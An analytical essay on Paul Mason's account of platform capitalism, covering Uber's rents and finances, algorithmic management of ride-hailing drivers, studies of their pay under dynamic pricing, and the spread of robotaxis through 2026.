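# Paul Mason on platform capitalism, the gig economy and the control of workers by algorithms

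## Paul Mason and his account of how platforms make money

Paul Mason (born 1960) is a British journalist and author who has written about companies such as Uber and Airbnb since the mid-2010s. These companies are platforms. Their software matches customers with people who supply a service, and they take a cut of each transaction. Much of the work they arrange is part of the gig economy, in which people are paid by the task, usually through an app and without an employment contract. Platform capitalism is an economy in which such companies control access to markets and earn money from that control.

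Mason grew up in Lancashire, the son of a lorry driver and a headmistress, and was by his own account "a Marxist at 16, a Trotskyist at 19", as the critic Rob Lucas records in *New Left Review*. He was deputy editor of *Computer Weekly* during the dot-com bubble, joined the BBC's *Newsnight* in 2001, later became its economics editor, and moved to Channel 4 News in 2013. He left in 2016 to work "outside the impartiality framework" of public service television, a phrase David Parker (2016) quotes in *Postcapitalism*. He has written a column for the *Guardian* and supported the Labour Party under Jeremy Corbyn and Keir Starmer. In 2016 he called himself a radical social democrat and denied being a revolutionary Marxist, but in 2019 he called himself an "actual Marxist".

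Mason's remarks on platforms draw on the theory in his book *PostCapitalism* (2015). Its introduction, which Clare Ozich and Simon Copland quote in *Postcapitalism*, an interview with him, describes a "mismatch between market systems and an economy based on information". A song file or a program costs money to make once and almost nothing to copy. Competition pushes its price towards the cost of one more copy, which is close to zero. To keep charging, a firm must stop other people from copying the product or own the only place where customers can get it, so information businesses tend towards monopoly. People also make useful things together without selling them, such as Wikipedia. Mason expects free, shared and publicly provided goods to displace most markets and wage labour over a long transition, and he calls the result postcapitalism.

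A taxi ride fits this theory badly. Uber can copy its app for nothing, but every ride takes a driver's time, burns fuel and wears down the car. In *Henryk Grossmann 2.0*, a Marxist review of the book, the media scholar Christian Fuchs (2016) argues more broadly that even pure information goods keep absorbing labour, because software needs new versions, updates and support. He notes that annual hours worked in German IT and information services rose from 765 million in 2000 to 1.069 billion in 2010. Software also depends, he argues, on miners in the Congo, assembly workers at Foxconn in China and pieceworkers on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. He cites profits, including Apple's $44.5 billion and Google's $13.7 billion in 2015, as evidence that value has not collapsed.

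Mason can answer the point about profits. In José Bellver's *Entrevista a Paul Mason* (2018), an interview for the Spanish journal *Papeles*, he argued that the prices Google, Amazon and Facebook charge would collapse if regulators enforced competition law. On that view, these companies make large profits because they are monopolies that keep prices from falling to zero. This reply weakens the theory, since high profits and low profits now both fit it. He has less to say about the labour. But his account of platforms doesn't depend on the zero-price theory. It needs only the claim that a company can take money from other people's work by standing between them and their customers, which Fuchs would be unlikely to dispute.

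### A flat in Sydney and the network effect

Mason set out the mechanism in a *Guardian* column of June 2015, "Airbnb and Uber's sharing economy is one route to dotcommunism". He starts from a flat in Sydney let through Airbnb and counts three layers of rent in the one transaction. Rent here means economic rent, which is income from owning something others need, beyond what it takes to bring that thing into use. The early nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo had landowners in mind, since the owner of a fertile field collects more than the owner of a poor one without doing any more work. In Mason's scheme, Airbnb collects the same kind of rent because it owns the place where host and guest find each other, though it neither built the flat nor cleans it.

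Host and guest could in principle go elsewhere, but Mason argues that they mostly stay because of the network effect, the gain in usefulness to each user when more people join a network. He traces the idea from Theodore Vail to Robert Metcalfe. Vail, who ran the American telephone company AT&T, observed in 1908 that a telephone is worthless without someone at the other end of the line, and that its value grows with the number of connections. Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet standard for linking computers, proposed that the value of a network rises with the square of the number of users. His formula is based on counting the possible pairs of users. Among *n* users there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 10 users have 45 and 100 users have 4,950. Ten times the membership therefore gives 110 times the connections, while the cost of adding members rises roughly in a straight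 line.

The formula assumes that every connection is worth the same, which is doubtful for telephones and plainly wrong for taxis. A passenger needs only one nearby car. Extra drivers shorten the wait, but cutting it from eight minutes to four matters more than cutting it from four to two, and a new driver in Leeds does nothing for anyone in Sydney. Still, Uber's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026) tell investors that each addition to supply in a city makes rides cheaper and quicker to arrive, which attracts more customers. Ride-hailing therefore has a real network effect, but it is local and has diminishing returns, so it should protect Uber less securely than network effects protect Facebook.

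Mason is most interested in who owns the gain. Every host who joins Airbnb makes it more useful to guests, and every guest makes it more useful to hosts. Users produce this improvement by joining, but the company that owns the software can charge for it. In 2015 Mason considered such companies more transparent than the older internet monopolies, and he did not see them as simply parasites. The comparison has some merit, because a guest on Airbnb pays a stated fee, whereas the user of a free search engine gives up data and attention whose value nobody states. He treated the sharing platforms as a possible step towards something better, provided that society took them over.

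Lucas, in New Left Review, takes a darker view of the same mechanism. He argues that network effects have made technology companies into "towering edifices" with despotic power inside their own realms, and that a theory that sets networks against hierarchies has trouble explaining networks that produce hierarchies. He also doubts that unpaid, cooperative production is growing at all now that commercial sites have enclosed most of the web, and he suspects that people spend far fewer hours on free software than on paid work on proprietary algorithms. Mason told Bellver that Madrid alone had about 800 postcapitalist projects, from anarchist bakeries to time banks, but a single count in one city cannot show growth, so it does not answer Lucas's doubt. Lucas's point about hierarchy is a weaker objection to the 2015 column, whose argument already depends on the difference between a network and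 its owner.

### One fare, divided up

In a hypothetical example, a passenger pays £20 for a taxi ride and the platform takes a 25% commission, so £5 goes to the platform and £15 to the driver. If fuel, insurance and wear on the car come to £5, the driver keeps £10 for the work.

Only part of the £5 is rent, because the platform has to process the payment, maintain the maps, answer complaints, insure the trip and give its investors an ordinary return. Suppose all of that costs £4. The remaining £1 is economic rent in the strict sense, because the platform would still provide the service without it. If drivers and passengers could easily meet through a rival that charged £4, competition would remove the extra pound. The platform can charge it only as long as the network effect makes leaving hard, since a driver or passenger who switches to an empty app can't get a trip there.

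The receipt for a ride-hailing trip doesn't show the gain from the network. The passenger might wait four minutes instead of the twelve a telephone booking would have taken, and the driver might cover fewer miles with an empty car. The passenger, driver and platform all benefit, but how they divide the gain depends on who can most easily walk away. Mason argues that this is usually the platform.

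Free-market critics regard the same £20 as the proceeds of an ordinary sale. Ryan Bourne, then head of public policy at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, reviewed the book for City AM in *Paul Mason's Postcapitalism*. He argued that the gig economy lets people use their skills and possessions outside corporate structures. Spare rooms and private cars that used to sit idle now earn money. Technology has extended the market to personal assets, and so, Bourne wrote, "this is not post-capitalism, this is capitalism proper". He added that Mason, in welcoming the gig economy, had unwittingly accepted the voluntary exchange that neoliberals had always wanted.

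Bourne's description of what Uber and Airbnb do is hard to fault, and Mason later concedes most of it. The phrase about corporate structures is less convincing. The driver in the example has no employer in the usual sense but can reach the passenger only through a corporation, which takes a quarter of the fare. The exchange between driver and passenger may be entirely voluntary, but the corporation still takes a share because it owns the platform that connects them, and Bourne's review does not discuss this.

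### The harsher view of 2018

By the time of the *Papeles* interview, Mason no longer saw these companies as a promising intermediate stage. He told Bellver that Airbnb, Uber, TaskRabbit and WeWork were loss-making, rent-seeking corporations funded by money that had accumulated offshore because it had no better use. He would not call them technology companies. He said their purpose was to insert themselves between a business and its customers and demand payment, which came out of value that workers and entrepreneurs had created. He also used the term "algorithmic control" for the power that companies gain over people by predicting their behaviour through their phones.

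The new element is finance. Mason put the central banks' monetary expansion since the 2008 crisis at 20 trillion dollars. Money was cheap, and investors looking for returns turned to start-ups. He singled out SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, which he described as an alliance of Japanese and Saudi capital that funds businesses able to destroy other businesses while adding nothing of value to the world. Excess money was thus keeping an unsustainable technology sector going, and he thought the arrangement could not last.

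Companies that collect rent ought to be making money, but these companies were losing it. The charitable reading, which Mason does not spell out, is that investors covered years of losses on cheap rides so that Uber could become the place where everyone looks for a car, and expected to charge for access afterwards. The claim that such businesses add no value is harder to defend. In his own 2015 column, Mason had started from the extra usefulness that networks create and asked who should own it, which assumes that they do create value.

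### What Uber's accounts show

Mason was right about losses at the time. Uber's operating income, the profit from running the business before interest and tax, turned positive only in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). Its accumulated deficit, the running total of its past losses, had reached $32.8 billion at the end of 2022, according to the company filings collected in edgar.tools' *Uber Technologies, Inc*. Uber's financial position has been very different since then, as its annual results show (Uber, 2026).

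| Uber, billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross bookings (what customers paid, before tips) | 162.8 | 193.5 |
| Revenue | 44.0 | 52.0 |
| Operating income | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Net income | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| of which one-off tax benefit | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Accumulated deficit at year end | 20.7 | 10.6 |

Uber's 2025 net income overstates how well the business is doing, because about half of it came from a tax benefit. Uber could record that benefit because it now expects enough profit to set its old losses against. Operating income is a better guide, and it doubled in a year. The improvement has continued. *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's November filing, gives operating income of $1.4 billion and net income of $512 million for the third quarter of 2026. By the end of 2025, Uber had still lost $10.6 billion more than it had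 earned over its lifetime, so it had relied substantially on investors' money.

The timing counts against Mason's explanation. Central banks raised interest rates steeply in 2022 and 2023, which should have ruined a company that depended on cheap money, but Uber made its first operating profit in those years. Although cheap money may well have built Uber, the company has turned out not to need it to survive. WeWork, which leased offices and sublet them, filed for bankruptcy in November 2023 and fits Mason's description much better.

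Uber's accounts only partly show whether its profits are rent. Operating income in 2025 was 2.9% of gross bookings, or about 58 cents on a $20 order, averaged over rides, meals and freight. Rides alone earned 7.4% of bookings in the last quarter of 2025, on Uber's own adjusted measure and before central overheads. Both figures are far below a 25% commission, so most of what the platform takes goes on costs, which favours the view that Uber mainly sells a service on a thin margin. Mason could reply that some of those costs, such as the $4.9 billion Uber spent on sales and marketing, pay for defending its position and do little for the ride itself. He could also argue that the rise in the margin on bookings from 1.7% to 2.9% in a single year is what one would expect of a company that had begun to charge for access, although a company spreading fixed costs over more trips would show the same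 rise.

Of all Uber's income, advertising comes closest to what Mason means by rent. According to the prepared remarks, it brings in well over $2 billion in annualised revenue, up more than 50% on the year before. Part of the growth came from sponsored listings, for which restaurants and shops pay to appear more prominently in the delivery app. A restaurant's payment buys a better place in a list that Uber controls, in front of customers the restaurant cannot easily reach otherwise, but doesn't change the meal or the distance the courier rides.

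## How algorithms control workers and what this does to their autonomy

Drivers depend on Uber's software as much as restaurants do, because it selects which driver to offer the next trip and sets the price. Researchers call this algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price, monitor and rate work and to discipline workers. Mason's term, algorithmic control, is much broader because it covers control by states as well as companies, over citizens and consumers as well as workers.

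### Mason's argument from prediction to control

In *Governments are now controlling us through phone algorithms*, Penguin's extract from his defence of humanism, *Clear Bright Future* (2019), Mason argues that unequal knowledge produces unequal power. In his account, companies and governments can follow what people do and think through the screens of their devices, while the people have no right even to know about it. He reasons that an organisation that can predict what people will do next can influence it. In a Huck interview from the same year, *Paul Mason on robots, revolt & why capitalism is fucked*, he said most people accept that knowledge is power, but few realise how far anyone who holds thousands of facts about them can control them.

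In the interview with Bellver, he went further and said that companies able to anticipate behaviour necessarily control it. That doesn't follow, since an astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second without influencing it. Prediction gives control only to someone who can also change the conditions the other person faces, such as the price on offer or the penalty for refusing. A platform can change these conditions for its workers many times a day. Mason's argument is therefore stronger for an Uber driver than for a voter looking at political adverts, although in 2019 he seems to have worried more about the voter.

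Mason argues that three decades of letting market forces run their lives and overrule their democratic rights may have prepared millions of people to accept control by machines at some point in the next hundred years. He asks readers whether they would let a machine that could run the country better than the government make the important decisions in their lives, and whether they would change their behaviour to anticipate its decisions. He expects them to refuse, then replaces the word "machine" with "market". He also sees a longer process in industry, where employers have spent 200 years moving workers "to the side" of production to watch over machines that have temporary and limited autonomy. He fears that humanity will step aside for good once machines can give themselves instructions.

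The comparison is suggestive, but Mason gives no evidence that people who defer to markets obey software more readily. Drivers have a simpler reason to obey, which is that they lack alternatives. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, studied Uber's pay system with British drivers, one of whom said that they had all agreed to the latest version "because we do not have any other option". Uber's app also differs from a market with many buyers and sellers, where nobody sets the price, because Uber sets both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay.

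Mason's clearest example from work, given in the Bellver interview, is of cleaners whose company hires and dismisses them by text message and can call them in at an hour's notice. They never meet a manager, who only has to tick a box when a message confirms the cleaning. When Mason worked at the BBC, he answered the phone with "Paul Mason, BBC", and he doubted that any of these cleaners answered with their firm's name. He said that the job is just a kind of torture and that they identify with their lives outside work.

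Mason was talking about identity here, because Bellver had asked whether people need productive work for reasons other than money. His example doesn't require an algorithm, since a person still ticks the box and nobody predicts what the cleaners will do. The cleaners are casual workers supervised by phone, and a ride-hailing app controls its drivers' work much more closely.

### How a ride-hailing app manages a driver

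The driver's phone reports its position, and the app records when the driver reaches the pickup, how long the trip takes and how the passenger rates it. The passenger's rating partly replaces a supervisor's assessment. The company also keeps a history of when and where each driver works and which offers the driver accepts. An essay in the Green European Journal cites a study that counted 80 data points on each Uber driver. Woodcock (2021) explains in *The Limits of Algorithmic Management* that transport suits this kind of monitoring because a trip has a clear beginning and end, so software can time every stage and the customer can report on the rest.

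The Uber app shows drivers each trip request with a short countdown. Mehmet, who has driven for Uber in London for almost nine years, has about six seconds to decide whether to accept. He is one of 11 workers who describe their jobs in Sharp's *The human price of dynamic pay*, a report for the Trades Union Congress, which campaigns against dynamic pay. Khurram, another London driver, says Uber often withholds details such as extra stops until after he has accepted.

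The price of a trip used to follow a simple formula. Vladimir, who started in 2016, could put the mileage and time into a spreadsheet and work out exactly what he would get. Uber took 20% of the fare, and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended it across the UK. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently, according to the place, the time, the likelihood that someone will cancel, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

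Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", using drivers' preferences and behaviour patterns. This is very close to what Mason describes, because the company watches what drivers do, predicts what they will accept and adjusts the offer. It is less clear how far pay already differs from person to person. The Green European Journal reports an experiment in which drivers compared their phones side by side and found different offers for the same trip 63% of the time. Such a test can't show whether the drivers' histories caused the difference, since the phones may also receive offers at different times.

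Platforms rarely give direct orders, which Woodcock attributes to employment law. A company that treats its workers as self-employed risks a legal challenge if it directs them as an employer would, so it nudges them instead. Surge pricing, which can raise pay to three or four times the normal rate, draws drivers to busy places. In 2017, when drivers tried to log off, Uber might tell them they were $10 short of a round-looking sum and ask if they were sure they wanted to stop.

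Drivers can't measure the risk of refusing trips. In workshops with Binns and colleagues, drivers suspected that the app passed them over if their acceptance rate, the share of offered trips they take, fell too low. This suspicion is enough to change what drivers do. After turning down two jobs, one wondered whether the system was ignoring him and decided to accept the next one whether it suited him or not. The researchers found that drivers whose hourly pay held up after 2023 tended to accept somewhat more trips, but the difference was small and doesn't settle whether Uber penalises refusals. Drivers also face the threat of deactivation, in which the company closes their account and so ends their work. Woodcock describes platforms threatening it over slow deliveries or inefficient routes.

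Uber drivers in Britain can see what a trip pays before accepting it, but not how Uber calculated the pay. When Uber introduced dynamic pricing, it removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly statements, and it bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. Since around the end of 2024, the app has shown drivers Uber's average cut for the week, but not its cut of any single trip. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) reports that drivers work out the other rules from their effects. The earlier research it reviews includes an analysis of more than a million posts on driver forums, where drivers most wanted to know the rules for pricing, promotions, routing and dispatch.

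Contesting a decision is harder still. Mehmet sometimes takes the M25 motorway to get passengers to the airport on time, and Uber has refused to pay for the extra miles. When its support staff promise to escalate his complaint, he takes this to mean they are closing it. Another driver, who challenged Uber's share of a fare, was told in effect that he had agreed to the price by taking the trip. Drivers can also use data protection law to demand their records, but they typically receive 40 to 45 files that few people could interpret without help.

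### What the studies of Uber drivers found

Academic evidence linking knowledge and power at Uber predates *Clear Bright Future*. Rosenblat and Stark spent nine months studying Uber drivers' experiences for *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016). They found that Uber, which promoted drivers as free and independent entrepreneurs, had significant indirect control over how they did the job, and that this control rested on inequalities of information and power that the app created.

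Binns and colleagues measured changes in pay by analysing 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. They compared pay in the year before dynamic pricing with pay in the year after, adjusting for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

| Average pay per hour | Year before | Year after |
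|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Only time driving to a pickup or on a trip | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough estimate of the share of logged-in time that Uber paid for, which fell from 60% to 53%. By this estimate, about four fifths of the fall in hourly pay came from longer unpaid waiting, and the rest from lower pay for the driving itself. Uber can let too many drivers queue for too few trips without predicting anyone's behaviour. Waiting drivers cost it almost nothing and make the service look quick. One driver complained that customers credited artificial intelligence for the speed when there were simply "a lot more drivers out there just sitting around".

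The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers* (2025) reports that Uber's commission rose from around 25% to 29%. This figure is the median, and the mean stayed at 25%. Uber now takes more than half the fare on some trips and loses money on others, and its share tends to be larger when the fare is high. After paying the driver, it kept £11.70 for each hour of driving, up 38% from £8.47 in an earlier period. The study doesn't describe these sums as adjusted for inflation, and British prices rose steeply in between, so the real increase is probably smaller. In the United States, *FairFare* (Calacci and colleagues, 2025) found an average cut of 30% across 76,625 rides by 45 drivers.

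The change also affected drivers unevenly, which averages don't show. Of the 114 drivers with records covering both years, 93 earned less per hour after dynamic pricing and 21 earned more.

The claim that pay became unpredictable has weaker support. Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on one year's trips, using over 60 facts about each trip, and tested how well it predicted pay in another year. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score below 0 means the model does worse than guessing the average every time. A model trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 data scored −54 on 2023. The researchers conclude that drivers' accumulated knowledge may have lost its value, but a model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on 2023 and 0.83 on 2024. Something was odd about the 2022 data, and they found that one field in Uber's records changed its meaning that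 year. A model trained on 2023 data did well on 2024, so even if dynamic pricing disrupted the old patterns, new ones soon formed. An individual driver, who can't pool 258 people's records, would find them much harder to spot.

These drivers had volunteered through an organisation that campaigns for them, and they are a tiny part of the roughly 100,000 who drive for Uber in the UK. The researchers also accept that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay and waiting from other changes, such as passenger demand or the number of drivers. Uber said it did not recognise the figures, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop* (2025). It said its UK drivers had earned over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, more than in the same period a year earlier, and that they had total flexibility and a weekly breakdown of earnings.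 Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive for longer, so this doesn't refute the main finding.

A change at Lyft, Uber's American rival, tests more directly whether information matters. In February 2024 Lyft guaranteed drivers a minimum share of what passengers pay and began to show them more about their earnings on each ride. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) finds that the guarantee and the information had separate effects. Drivers worked longer hours, spent more of them on trips and earned more per hour, especially those who had earned least before. Some evidence also suggested that drivers used the information strategically. This supports Mason's view that knowledge affects who has power, although Lyft chose to give up some of its advantage.

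### Life without a human boss

Shaf Hussain, a food courier and trade union leader in London, told the Green European Journal that the gig economy offers "zero rights and zero protection". He also said he didn't think he could ever work for someone again. He came to gig work from a one-month contract at the supermarket Waitrose, where he had fallen out with his line manager. He knows the companies control couriers, but he likes having no human boss.

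In *Algorithmic Domination in the Gig Economy*, the political theorists Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) help to explain how Mason can be right on both points. They draw on republican philosophy, which holds that people are unfree when someone else has uncontrolled power over them, even if that person leaves them alone. In the usual example, a slave with a kind master may go years without an order but has no protection if the master's mood changes. Muldoon and Raekstad define algorithmic domination as subjection to an uncontrolled power whose operations are determined by an algorithm.

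On this account, a driver who can choose his hours and refuse trips may still lack autonomy, because he has no say when Uber replaces the pay formula, hides the fare or closes his account. Hussain has escaped a supervisor's interference, which is a real gain, but he remains exposed to a company's power to change his terms. His supermarket job exposed him to such power too, and Muldoon and Raekstad accept that algorithms extend an old form of control. In their view, software lets a company intervene in more detail than any human supervisor could, with less room for the worker to negotiate.

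Their definition depends heavily on the word "uncontrolled". A courier with three apps on his phone can leave a bad platform, and courts and unions can restrain it too, so domination is better understood as a matter of degree. Mehmet is near the more dominated end, because Uber has so much of the London market that he sees no alternative. He works early mornings and early evenings because those are the hours that pay. Barbara, a courier in Belfast who lives on her earnings, told the Green European Journal that she sometimes works 15 hours a day. Flexible hours are worth more to someone topping up another income.

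Muldoon and Raekstad also correct Mason's account of control by machines. They argue that the domination comes from the relationship between a company's owners and its workers, and they think a cooperative could use similar software without dominating anybody. Khurram had reached the same conclusion as a driver. When Uber blamed the system for a bad fare, he answered, "you're still controlling that system".

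Woodcock believes that researchers exaggerate how much control the software gives platforms. Managers worried about slack workers long before computers, and he traces platform supervision back through call centres to the factory. When he and a Deliveroo rider gathered their own data on the rider's work, they learned little that riders didn't already know about low pay and danger. Woodcock accepts that platforms manage most workers most of the time through nudges and deactivation, but they have few managers and few other means of control when couriers strike. Uber drivers have also logged off together to create a shortage and push up surge prices.

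Mason was writing before dynamic pricing reached Britain. A company that can price each trip separately has more influence over individual drivers than he described. But the Oxford pay figures support his general view, because most of the lost income came from waiting. Nineteenth-century dock companies used crowds of casual labourers in much the same way.

### The workers missing from *PostCapitalism*

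Mason was much more hopeful about technology at work in his earlier books. In *Why It's Kicking Off Everywhere*, his book on the protests of the early 2010s, he wrote that the network had begun to erode "the military-style hierarchy of the boss and underlings at work". In Prospect's *Paul Mason's guide to a post-capitalist future*, an interview about *PostCapitalism*, he credited the internet with creating a new kind of person, the "networked individual", and said all visions of social justice must now begin with that person.

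Yorke, in *Paul Mason's fully automated reformism*, a Marxist review of *PostCapitalism*, objects that this figure is fairly privileged, someone who writes programs or launches a start-up. Young people in a call centre or at Sports Direct, a British retailer, experience information technology as surveillance and pressure to work faster, and the technology strengthens the hierarchy that Mason thought it was eroding. Yorke argues that such workers cannot feature in *PostCapitalism* because they don't fit its account of who will change society. The research on Uber drivers lends considerable support to this objection.

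In *Clear Bright Future*, Mason now treats networks as a means of control as well as liberation. His website presents the book as a case for the right to resist control by algorithms. The resistance he proposes in the book starts with individuals refusing to "perform" as market routines demand, which is risky for Uber drivers because the company can close their accounts.

There is less sign that he looked at the workplace. In the Penguin extract, workers appear mainly as people whom industry has moved aside. Anderson's sympathetic and detailed review, *Paul Mason's Socialist Humanist Manifesto*, discusses the book's treatment of debt, online abuse, artificial intelligence and fascism but doesn't mention surveillance at work. The review may have left this out, but the book's politics also suggest that the workplace was not Mason's focus. According to a review in the P2P Foundation's *Radical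 Humanism and Anthromodernism for the 21st Century*, he still puts the networked individual in the place of the working class, and considers that individual closer to a liberated humanity than the coal miners of his grandfather's generation. The reviewer asks why he couldn't speak of a networked working class instead. Drivers who compare offers on their phones and pool their records to find out how much Uber takes would fit that description well.

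## Cheap labour, automation and the future of driving work

Uber can keep drivers waiting because their unpaid time costs it almost nothing. In his December 2016 column *Our economic problem isn’t robots, it’s low-wage car-washes*, Mason argued that cheap labour also discourages companies from buying machines. A car wash used to be a machine, he wrote, and "now it means five guys with rags". He reported that Britain had 20,000 hand car washes, only about 1,000 of them regulated, and that the number of rollover machines, whose brushes pass over a parked car, had fallen from 9,000 to 4,200 over ten years. He called this "a kind of reverse industrialisation" and blamed free-market policy combined with a global labour market.

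Mason thought Britain's immediate problem was closer to the opposite of mass job losses to robots. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, had just given a speech that mentioned automation, and the *Sun* had warned that robots would take 15 million British jobs.

### The wage at which the machine wins

The following figures, which are assumed and not Mason's, illustrate the argument. Five workers wash cars for eight hours a day. A machine with one attendant can wash as many cars, and the machine costs £200 a day in finance, repairs, power and space.

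| Cost per day | At £4 an hour | At £8 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five workers | £160 | £320 |
| Machine and one attendant | £232 | £264 |

At an hourly wage of *w* pounds, the workers cost 40*w* and the machine costs 200 + 8*w*. The costs are equal when *w* is 200/32, or £6.25. The owner saves money by hiring five people if the wage is lower than that, and by buying the machine if it is higher.

The legal minimum wage for workers aged 25 and over was then £7.20 an hour. On these assumptions, an owner who obeyed the law would buy the machine, and hand washing would survive only where owners paid illegally low wages. That fits Mason's figure for regulation, and his complaint that police raids on car washes pick up trafficked migrants without stopping the traffickers or raising wages. It also suggests that some of what he blames on globalisation comes from a failure to enforce existing law.

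The threshold depends on the machine's daily cost, falling to £3.13 at £100 a day and rising to £9.38 at £300. Spread over ten years of 300 working days, a £60,000 purchase price comes to only £20 a day, less than one worker's pay even at £4 an hour. The purchase price, which Mason stresses, therefore can't explain much by itself. Repairs and space may matter more, or motorists may prefer a hand wash. Mason's figures show that machines disappeared while hand washes multiplied, but not how much of the change was due to wages.

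He expected the process to reverse if unions and government pushed wages up. Companies would automate quickly, hand car washing would shrink to a couple of thousand luxury businesses, and productivity would rise. Fast food offers some support for this. The economic historian Aaron Benanav points out that many European workers in the industry already work alongside touchscreens and often earn more than American ones.

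### Driverless cars and the 47% estimate

A few weeks before the car-wash column, an employment tribunal ruled in favour of Uber drivers who claimed employment rights. In *The battle over Uber and driverless cars*, published in the *Guardian* on 31 October, Mason (2016) supported their claim but warned that driverless cars might soon make the drivers redundant.

The column drew on *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 report by the Oxford Martin School researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, according to the school's *The battle over Uber and driverless cars* (2016). They estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With other machine-learning specialists, they judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations, then trained a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. They assessed what machines would be able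 to do and did not try to predict how many jobs employers would actually automate.

That omission matters a great deal for Mason, because machines could wash cars decades ago, yet his own column describes people replacing the machines. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, later estimated that 14% of jobs were at high risk of automation and another 32% were likely to change significantly. Thirteen years after Frey and Osborne's report, far fewer than half of American jobs have disappeared, but that alone can't refute their figure, because it measured exposure to automation.

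Mason's two columns are consistent only if cheap labour delays automation without stopping it. Such a delay is likely in driving, because most Uber drivers supply their own cars. A platform that switches to robotaxis no longer has to pay drivers enough to turn up, but it must buy and maintain the cars, according to *UCLA Anderson Review*'s account of research by Castro, Gao and Martin. The researchers expect platforms to use both human drivers and autonomous cars for years.

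Employment rights would make drivers more expensive and so strengthen the case for robotaxis. By the reasoning of the car-wash column, the rights Mason supported would bring forward the redundancy he warned of.

### Where robotaxis had reached by 2026

*Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that the world's commercial robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles in roughly 20 cities. If each robotaxi replaced three drivers, a ratio that Castro, Gao and Martin consider, the fleet would do the work of 24,000 people, about a quarter of the number who drive for Uber in Britain.

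Growth has been fast, however. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, quadrupled its trips in 2025 and provided about 400,000 paid rides a week by early 2026, Quartz reported. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company opened there in September, its fourth new American city that month. The research firm YipitData estimated that robotaxis took 15% of ride-hailing bookings by value in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026). S&P Global expects robotaxis to make about 10% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 and as many as human drivers around 2041.

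Wages alone don't explain where driverless cars operate. Labour is expensive in San Francisco, which fits Mason's argument, but Baidu also runs driverless taxis in Wuhan, where drivers earn far less. Local rules matter too, as Britain shows.

The British government opened applications to run self-driving taxis on 22 May 2026, according to the taxi-trade report *Britons closer to booking driverless taxis and buses* (PHTM, 2026). The permit rules had taken effect a week earlier, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) expects the rest of the Automated Vehicles Act to follow from late 2027. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, but under the older private hire licences, which require a licensed driver to sit at the wheel and take legal responsibility for the journey. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explained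 that no operator in London had by then completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process. *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the cars still had drivers at the start of November.

Ten years after Mason's column, software can do the driving he said it would do, but in London people are still employed as drivers. In Britain at least, redundancy has come more slowly than he feared.

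### What happened to drivers' pay

The best evidence on pay comes from Gridwise, an American company whose app tracks drivers' earnings. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* reports the results of Gridwise's first study, which compared four robotaxi cities with the country as a whole between July 2024 and July 2025. A newer edition, Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, adds Atlanta and covers the two years to the second quarter of 2026. It also tracks the platform's fee as a share of what the passenger pays.

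| | Drivers' hourly pay, 2024 to 2025 | Platform's fee rate, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −46.3% |
| Austin | −5.3% | −18.4% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −12.9% |
| Atlanta | no figure | −28.7% |
| National comparison | +1.0% | +6.9% |

The pay column shows a larger fall for drivers in Austin, which had only about 100 Waymo cars at the time, than in Phoenix, where Waymo had run driverless taxis for years. If robotaxis were the main cause, Phoenix would probably have had the larger fall. Drivers whom The Rideshare Guy interviewed in Austin reported losing 30% to 40% of their income, far more than the average, and almost all of them blamed Waymo.

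In another comparison, Gridwise found that drivers in the five cities completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, compared with a 2.6% fall nationally. The drop in Los Angeles was nearly 10%. Pay per trip rose in most of these cities, but hourly base pay fell in three of them, which again suggests longer waits between passengers.

The 2026 edition, however, reports that in San Francisco the median platform fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip while the median passenger price stayed at $16.95, and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. Mason's account of rent would predict this if Waymo had given passengers an alternative, and drivers seem to have received part of the money the platforms gave up.

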